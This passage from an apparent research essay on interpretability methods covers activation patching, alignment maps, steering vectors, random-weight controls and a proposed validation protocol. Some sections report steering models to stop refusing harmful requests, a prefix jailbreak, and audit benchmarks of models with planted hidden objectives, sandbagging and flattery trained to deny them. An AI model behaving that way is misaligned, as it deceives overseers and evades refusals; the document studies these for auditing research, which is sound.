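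Wu and colleagues also object that the null-part test can reject the right answer. In their example the right answer is the direction (0, 0, 1), which splits into a null part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch from z = 5 into z = 1 along the remainder, the output rises only to 1.8 instead of 5. But the remainder has a length of only 0.45, and the patching formula requires a length of 1. They expect rescaling to make the failure worse, but it raises the output to the full 5. The "illusory" direction then passes too, because the network has only one output and all directions that affect it have the same remainder once rescaled, so this tiny network can't be used to judge the test.

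They argue more broadly that activations vary along null directions in normal use, so a genuine representation may have a large null part. Such a representation can still pass the rescaled test. If v points along the exact difference between two inputs' activations, removing its null part and rescaling leaves the effect on the component's output unchanged.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and also found that patching in the MLP flipped about 4 per cent of predictions, while patching in the residual stream flipped 70 per cent. They read the 4 per cent as a failure to find anything, and add that a patch can close half the gap between the right and wrong names without changing behaviour, for instance by lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. In this task, however, the right name is typically about 33 times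 as probable as the wrong one. Closing 46.7 per cent of that gap cuts the ratio to about 6, which is a substantial change for one component.

Their criticism of the fact experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model return the other prompt's answer, and it would probably not work for other facts.

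Later work treats the problem as one of activations unlike the model's usual ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many common interventions produce such activations, which can be harmless but can also activate hidden pathways. It proposes penalizing divergence from the usual activations. In the tiny network, such a penalty would favour (1, 0, 1)/√2, because patching along it gives exactly the activations for z = −1. The paper offers no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that this is hard partly because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

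### Aligning any network with any algorithm

A direction is a very restricted way to describe what a layer represents. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examine what happens if researchers relax this restriction.

They start from an algorithm that the network might be using. For the name task, the algorithm first determines whether a sentence has the pattern ABAB ("A and B … A gave it to") or ABBA ("A and B … B gave it to"). It then answers B in the first case and A in the second. To test whether a layer contains the pattern variable, they proceed as follows:

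1. An invertible function, the alignment map, converts the layer's activations into new coordinates.
2. They choose some of these coordinates to stand for the variable and replace their values with those from another sentence.
3. The inverse of the map converts the result back into activations, and the network continues from there.

If the second sentence has the other pattern, the answer should switch to the other name. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. The optimizer adjusts the map, which in DAS is a rotation of the axes, to raise this share, so the map is part of the search.

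Sutter and colleagues prove that some map always gives a perfect score, whatever the algorithm, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
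- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, the proof works because no two inputs share the same activations, so the map can identify each input and assign the value the algorithm's variable should have for it. After a swap, the inverse map can choose activations that make the remaining layers give the algorithm's answer. The map itself therefore computes the algorithm, and the network only has to keep different inputs distinguishable and be able to produce each output.

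A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn from examples, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. In one task, a small network received four vectors and had to decide whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" had the same truth value. With linear maps, two plausible algorithms fitted the first two layers much better than the third. With a flexible non-linear map, they fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the choice of map. The most flexible map also scored over 80 per cent on a network with random weights.

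Not every algorithm fitted. One that copied the first vector scored around 50 per cent with every map, perhaps because even the non-linear maps were too small.

For the name task, they used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps gave perfect scores at every size when the models had random weights. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, and its scores depended on the map:

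| Alignment map | Score during training |
|---|---|
| Linear | Rises roughly with the model's own accuracy and is nearly perfect only at the end |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect as training advances |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Mostly high, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, even with random weights |

These scores came from test sentences that were not in the training data but used names that were. When the two sets shared no names, the score was low. The map had apparently learned something tied to particular names, whereas the algorithm works for any names.

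### Should the map be linear?

The main argument for linear maps is that they are less able to solve the task themselves. In the Pythia experiment, only the linear map's score closely followed what the model could do. Linear maps also suit how later components read the residual stream. An attention head, for example, first multiplies the residual stream by a matrix (after some rescaling), so the head can easily use information stored along a direction.

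A linear search assumes that networks store information linearly, but the definition of the test doesn't require this. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a linear search may miss it, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it is absent. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in clearly non-linear "onion" representations. According to the paper, nobody had yet found a non-linear representation of such a variable in a pretrained large language model. This is weak evidence that none exists, since most searches in those models used linear maps.

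Restricting the search to linear maps does not rule out false findings either. The misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues found are linear, and Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can link causally unrelated features in a way that mimics the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations were less prone to such errors than more general linear maps, but they failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map.

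Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the features are linear. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. Researchers can't choose by score alone, because a more flexible map can nearly always score higher.

### States that no prompt produces

A steering vector also puts a model into an altered internal state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same state, so the steered model's behavior may not show how the model would respond to an unusual prompt.

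Prompts are made of tokens, so one could in principle list them all, along with the one particular state each puts the model into. But activation space is continuous, so a random shift from one state on the list has zero probability of landing on another.

Researchers usually compute steering vectors from the model's own activations, so the vectors are not random. To cover this case, Mishra and colleagues consider the squared distance between a steered state and the state that some other prompt produces. This distance is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. They rule out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the distance is positive, so the two states almost surely differ. The result covers difference-of-means vectors and, they argue, carries over from random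 initial weights to trained models. Even if someone designs a vector to match another prompt's state at one token, the states almost surely differ at the next.

The theorem is about whether states are exactly equal, not how far apart they are. A steering vector shrunk to a billionth of its length would almost surely still give an unreachable state, but the model would behave as before. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work. The proof also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round them.

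In their experiments, they steered three small chat models either to stop refusing harmful requests or to adopt an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each. They then tried to recover a prompt from the activations one token at a time, testing every token in the vocabulary. This recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations but failed at the first token for all the steered ones. When they instead chose the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it normally.

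Failure at the first token is not very surprising, because the activations there depend only on that token and so have no more possible states than the vocabulary has tokens. A longer prompt could come much closer at later positions, but this method searches only prompts of the original length.

A second experiment added up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers to the prompt. With 32 or more examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct often stopped refusing, but its activations were farther from the steered activations than they were with no examples. The examples and the steering vector therefore produced similar behaviour through different activations.

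A search designed to match the steered activations can do better. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a 2026 thesis from ETH Zürich, describes optimized text that made Gemma-2-2B answer in German on 86.7 per cent of 30 prompts, compared with 90.0 per cent for the steering vector itself. The text did not reproduce the steered activations exactly.

### What the model could do

Whether an unused mechanism matters depends on what the researcher claims about it. In the tiny network, moving x₁ and x₂ together changes the output. This is a fact about the weights, and it would be false for a network whose output ignored x₂. But it would be wrong to say that the network uses this direction to pass on its input.

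For some purposes, knowing what the model would do under intervention is enough. Makelov and colleagues note that a fact edit is meant to change the model, so an edit that works through a dormant pathway is not spurious. Its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact, however. Similarly, anyone who can download a model's weights can steer it, so a vector that stops the model from refusing requests is a real risk even if no prompt has the same effect.

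The same vector is weaker evidence of what users can do with text alone. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been further trained to withstand changes to its activations. Steering still stopped it from refusing in 91 per cent of cases, but a simple attack that made responses begin with "Here" never did. On the ordinary version, both methods worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Success with steering can therefore be a poor guide to success with text, although one failed attack does not show that the specially trained model is safe from all prompts.

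Whether a mechanism counts as unused also depends on which inputs the researcher has tried. In the tiny network, x₂ is zero for every possible input, but in GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues showed only that a direction is nearly dormant on sentences about two people and a gift. Other text might activate it, and then the intervention would have revealed something the model does in ordinary use.

A flexible alignment map needs more caution, because the intervention includes a second trained network. If an eight-layer map gets a perfect score on a language model with random weights, the score reflects the model and the map together. It shows only two things about the model alone, that the layer still contains enough information about the sentence and that some activations there lead to each answer.

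## How can one test whether a finding survives a change of search?

One can repeat the search with different settings, run it on networks that should give a different answer, and check the result against ordinary inputs. Researchers already use several such controls, which have shown that convincing explanations can appear even when there is nothing to explain.

### Random weights

The best-known control of this kind tests saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that a classifier's answer seems to depend on. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random ones, working down from the output layer, and recomputed the maps after each replacement. Maps of the plain gradient changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative entries to zero as the gradient passes back through the network, gave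 nearly the same map however many layers were random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the network.

For methods that roughly multiply the gradient by the image, the test result depended on how similarity was measured. In a photograph of a junco, the bird remained visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. Rankings of the pixels by importance also stayed similar, as long as they ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the class. When Adebayo and colleagues included that distinction, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

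The choice of test images also matters, because when an image contains only one object, a saliency map may have little besides that object to highlight, whatever the network has learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images with more than one object, where one network learned to name a digit and another to name a shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for a random network looked different, so the method passed.

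Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. A language model described a sample of the features, then used each description to judge whether marked words in a text were the ones that activated the feature. Features from trained and random models often got similar scores, especially at the larger sizes. Both scored much higher than features from a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

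A random network can do well on this test because it still treats each token consistently. For example, one feature in a randomized model responded to the word "small", which made the feature easy to describe correctly. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, while in random models features stayed specific to one or a few tokens. Trained models also had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

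*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social situations in a dead fish. If a researcher applies the same method to B random networks, and n of them score at least as high as the trained one, then

p = (1 + n)/(B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100, it is 0.0099.

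The paper applies this test to simple classifiers that predict from BERT's activations whether a film review is positive. At every layer, they did much better than guessing but not significantly better than the same classifiers on 100 random versions of BERT. BERT may still represent sentiment, since the words carry much of the information and random layers preserve some of it.

The random network therefore has to suit the question. In another test, the researchers predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, and kept its trained embeddings when they randomized the other layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. By the last layer, this had fallen to about 38 per cent in the randomized versions, while the trained model did clearly better. Because the randomized versions kept the trained embeddings, this comparison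 shows what the later layers add.

One can also randomize part of the explanation instead of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed some of an autoencoder's weights at random values, or limited how far they could move from those values, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing facts in the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. However, one version, called "soft-frozen", lets each feature's direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. A direction can meet this condition and still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction unrelated to the start, so this version can learn more than its name suggests.

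### Planted answers

A random control can show that a method finds explanations too easily, but not whether a particular explanation is right. To test that, researchers plant a known answer and check which searches recover it.

Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. When some directions were much more common than others, all four autoencoders explained 71 per cent of the variance. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, mostly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

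The difference was larger when all the directions were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while the similar BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200. TopK limits the number of active features for each input, whereas BatchTopK limits only the total over a batch of inputs. The stricter limit worked better even though the true number of active features varied from input to input. On a real model, where the true directions are unknown, a researcher could not have used the 71 per cent figure to tell which autoencoder's results to trust.

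*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested nine search methods on a ResNet50 image classifier with 12 planted flaws. One flaw made the network tend to label any photograph containing a fork as a cicada. Each method produced images meant to reveal what triggered each wrong label. Each group of 100 people saw the images from one method and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

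No method helped people succeed more than half the time. Two of the methods maximized the output unit for the wrong label. One searched in frequency coordinates and was among the worst, while the other searched over the weights of a small network that turns pixel positions into colours and was among the best. Since the unit was the same, the difference came from the search. Casper and colleagues got the highest score by showing people the images from all nine methods together, but the advantage over the best single method was not statistically significant. None of the methods reliably revealed flaws triggered by the style of an image, such as a wood-grain texture. Planted flaws tend to be strong associations, so real ones may be harder to find.

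Researchers have since planted hidden behaviours in language models to test whether investigators can find them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of these tests from 2025. In one, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting its reward. In another, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. A third used AI agents as investigators, which made the test repeatable, because people cannot investigate a model afresh once they know the answer.

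*AuditBench* contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Extra training makes the models less likely to admit to these behaviours. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model and makes ten guesses at its planted behaviour. When the agent could use only ordinary chat, one of its guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs.

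The agent could also give a model plain text to continue, outside the chat format. This option made almost no difference when the agent had to write the text itself, and in two thirds of runs the agent never tried it. When another model generated many varied texts, the success rate rose to 58.0 per cent. The possible inputs were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from searching them better.

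Adding a steering vector for honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent. The steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agent followed these leads. Without a planted answer to check against, an investigator might have mistaken such a confession for a discovery.

The results also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. The average success rate was 51.3 per cent for models trained on documents describing the behaviour, with milder training against confessing. It was 22.2 per cent for models trained on example conversations, with stronger training against confessing, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on these. Some of the successes may also reflect tuning. A sparse autoencoder helped the agent detect one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1, but the researchers had used that model,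 along with 11 others, to develop their tools.

### Several explanations can fit perfectly

Recovering a planted answer is a fair test only if no other answer fits equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this for circuits, which are parts of a network that can reproduce a behaviour on their own. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to list every circuit.

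They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit. They also started instead with two different algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where each could be running. Both algorithms fit perfectly, with a total of 159 possible placements.

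As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though the decline levelled off after four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

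The search was exhaustive, so a better optimizer would not help. A method that returns a single circuit must select it from many by some other criterion. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from their tiny networks, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

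Stricter requirements can reduce the number of explanations that fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a case in which either of two pathways is enough to produce the behaviour. Two equally simple circuits, each containing only one of the pathways, therefore both reproduce it. Intervening on single components distinguishes between explanations that reproduce the behaviour equally well.

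### A seven-step protocol

The protocol below combines these controls with methods from the earlier experiments on images, prompts and steering vectors. It is not a published or validated standard, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar workflow. Steps 2 to 5 test whether a finding is search-invariant, step 6 tests whether it is model-sensitive, and step 7 tests whether it applies to ordinary inputs.

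1. **State the claim before the search.** Write down what to measure and which result would count against the claim. The saliency maps show why the measure has to be part of this, since the same maps passed or failed depending on whether signs counted. If the idea for the claim came from looking at an earlier search, test it on new ones.

2. **Repeat with new seeds.** The variation between seeds shows how large a difference between two kinds of search must be to mean anything. Report every run, including its final objective value, since a run that ends far below the others is probably a failed search and not evidence of a second feature.

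3. **Change the coordinates but keep the feasible set.** The maxima stay where they are, but the searches may progress at different speeds, so compare them at the same objective value, not after the same number of steps. Measure this value without random transformations. If the results still look different, the model responds equally strongly to both, and the claim should cover only what they share.

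4. **Change the strength of the penalty and report the whole curve.** Start from no penalty and increase it until the unit hardly responds. A property that appears at only one setting, like the advertising in the prompts for the television neuron, needs that setting stated alongside it.

5. **Enlarge and shrink the feasible set.** Allow longer prompts, or images that a generator cannot draw, and see whether the objective rises and the property disappears. Then exclude the property itself, for instance by banning a word or removing all fine detail. If the search reaches nearly the same value without it, the unit does not need it.

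6. **Repeat on control models.** Use networks with random weights, networks of the same design with different training, and, if possible, networks with a planted answer. Tune the search, including the penalty, separately for each.

7. **Predict responses to ordinary inputs.** Choose inputs that played no part in the search, including some that activate the unit weakly or moderately. Compare the predictions with those of someone who has seen only the unit's top dataset examples. It also helps to check whether the optimized input takes the same path through the network as ordinary ones.

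Cardoso and colleagues suggest that feature visualization is less prone to spurious explanations than methods based on correlation, because it constructs inputs that cause the activation. Step 6 is still necessary, because an optimizer can also construct an input that causes strong activation in a unit with random weights, even though that unit has learned nothing.

### Comparing results from different search spaces

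Steps 3 to 5 can produce results that are hard to compare directly. Two pictures of a dog may share few pixel values, and two prompts with the same effect may share no tokens.

For images, one can use an encoder, a network that turns each image into a vector, as long as neither search used it. The raw similarity between two vectors is hard to interpret because images from the same kind of search often look alike regardless of the unit. A better measure is the difference

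D = sim(A₁, A₂) − sim(A₁, B₂)

where A₁ and A₂ are images for unit A from searches 1 and 2, B₂ is an image for another unit from search 2, and sim is the cosine similarity of their vectors. Averaged over many units and seeds, D is positive if the images contain information about the unit that survives the change of search. Wang and Ponce compared images for the same and different recording sites in this way.

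A low D can also mean that the encoder missed a resemblance. When Casper and colleagues gave their multiple-choice questions to CLIP, it did worse than people. Having people judge a sample of the images would help show whether the encoder missed something.

Prompts are easier to compare by the behaviour they produce. A researcher can sample responses to each prompt and estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, as Melamed and colleagues did for their garbled twins. The same method can compare a soft prompt with ordinary text. If both searches maximised the probability of the same response, both prompts will make that response likely by design, so a stronger test is to add each prompt to new questions and compare the answers.

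For steering vectors, the cosine between the vectors themselves can be misleading, as the formality example showed. Let h(v) be the activations of a later layer when vector v is added, and h(0) the activations without steering. For vectors v and w, one can compute

cos(h(v) − h(0), h(w) − h(0))

on prompts that neither search used, along with the divergence between the two next-token distributions. The researcher should first scale the vectors so that they have equally strong effects on the target behaviour, and include random vectors as a baseline. The later layer should not be one that the search was trained to match, as layer 16 was for the code vectors.

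### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether two units respond to fine detail. They visualize each unit twice, once by searching over pixels and once by searching over scaled frequencies (a Fourier search), and measure the share of each image's energy in high frequencies. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Pixel search | Fourier search |
|---|---|---|
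| Unit A | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Unit B | 0.70 | 0.10 |

A's images have a larger share of their energy in high frequencies than B's in both the pixel search and the Fourier search, so the claim that A's preferred image has more fine detail than B's survives the change of search. The pixel search alone might also suggest that A's preferred image is mostly fine detail, but the Fourier search contradicts this, since only a fifth of the energy in its image for A is in high frequencies.

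The comparison survives because both units go through the same searches. Suppose each share is the sum of a part that depends on the unit and a part that depends on the search:

share = unit part + search part

Switching from pixels to frequencies lowers both shares by 0.60, so the difference between A and B stays the same. In real searches, the two shares may change by different amounts. If the Fourier search suppressed the kind of detail A prefers more than the kind B prefers, their order could reverse.

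A more precise claim may fail even when the order holds. A's share of fine detail is twice B's in the Fourier search but only 1.14 times B's in the pixel search, so the twofold difference does not survive the change of search.

Repeating the search with different random seeds shows whether the difference could be due to chance. With ten runs for each unit and a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs, the standard error of the difference is 0.03 × √(2/10), or about 0.013. A difference of 0.10 is more than seven times as large. If the standard deviation were 0.15, the standard error would be 0.067, and the same difference would be weak evidence.

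The researcher should also compare the images at the same multiple of each unit's highest activation on photographs. If the pixel search raised A to three times its highest activation but B only to its highest, A's image might contain more noise simply because its search had gone further.

As controls, the researcher could repeat both searches on the corresponding two units in 20 networks with random weights. If A's counterpart leads by 0.10 or more in both searches in none of these networks, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If it does in three of them, the p-value is 4/21, or 0.19. These p-values assume the researcher chose A and B in advance. If they picked the pair with the largest difference out of hundreds of units, they must pick the pair in each random network the same way.

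The last step is to slightly blur a set of ordinary photographs. If the claim holds for photographs, A's activation should fall by a larger proportion than B's. If both fall by the same proportion, the difference between A and B may be real for optimized images but of little use for predicting how the units respond to photographs.

### Limits

Agreement between searches is weak evidence if they share a bias. Most image searches start from noise and follow gradients, and the manipulated networks described earlier produced misleading results in several versions of such searches at once. Adding an evolutionary search or a dataset search would be a stronger test than adding a fourth set of coordinates, although both kinds of search have biases of their own.

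A finding may still be real when searches disagree, because some search spaces may not contain the feature. Suppose a third search, through an image generator, gave both units in the example a high-frequency share of 0.05. The units may not differ, or the generator may be unable to produce the detail that distinguishes them. Comparing activations can help decide between these explanations. If the generator's images activate A much less than the pixel images do, they may lack what A responds to, or the generator search may have stopped too early.

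Finally, researchers have to decide which searches are reasonable to compare. They can make almost any finding look search-invariant by comparing nearly identical searches, or make it fail by including an absurd one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes a similar limitation in its own framework, which requires researchers to report how they set up a task but does not stop them from choosing a setup in which their favoured explanation wins. Planted answers offer a partly independent way to choose searches, since one that cannot recover a known feature is harder to justify including. But the *AuditBench* results show that a tool that works on one kind of planted behaviour may fail on another, and nobody knows which kind most resembles the behaviours that arise in ordinary training.
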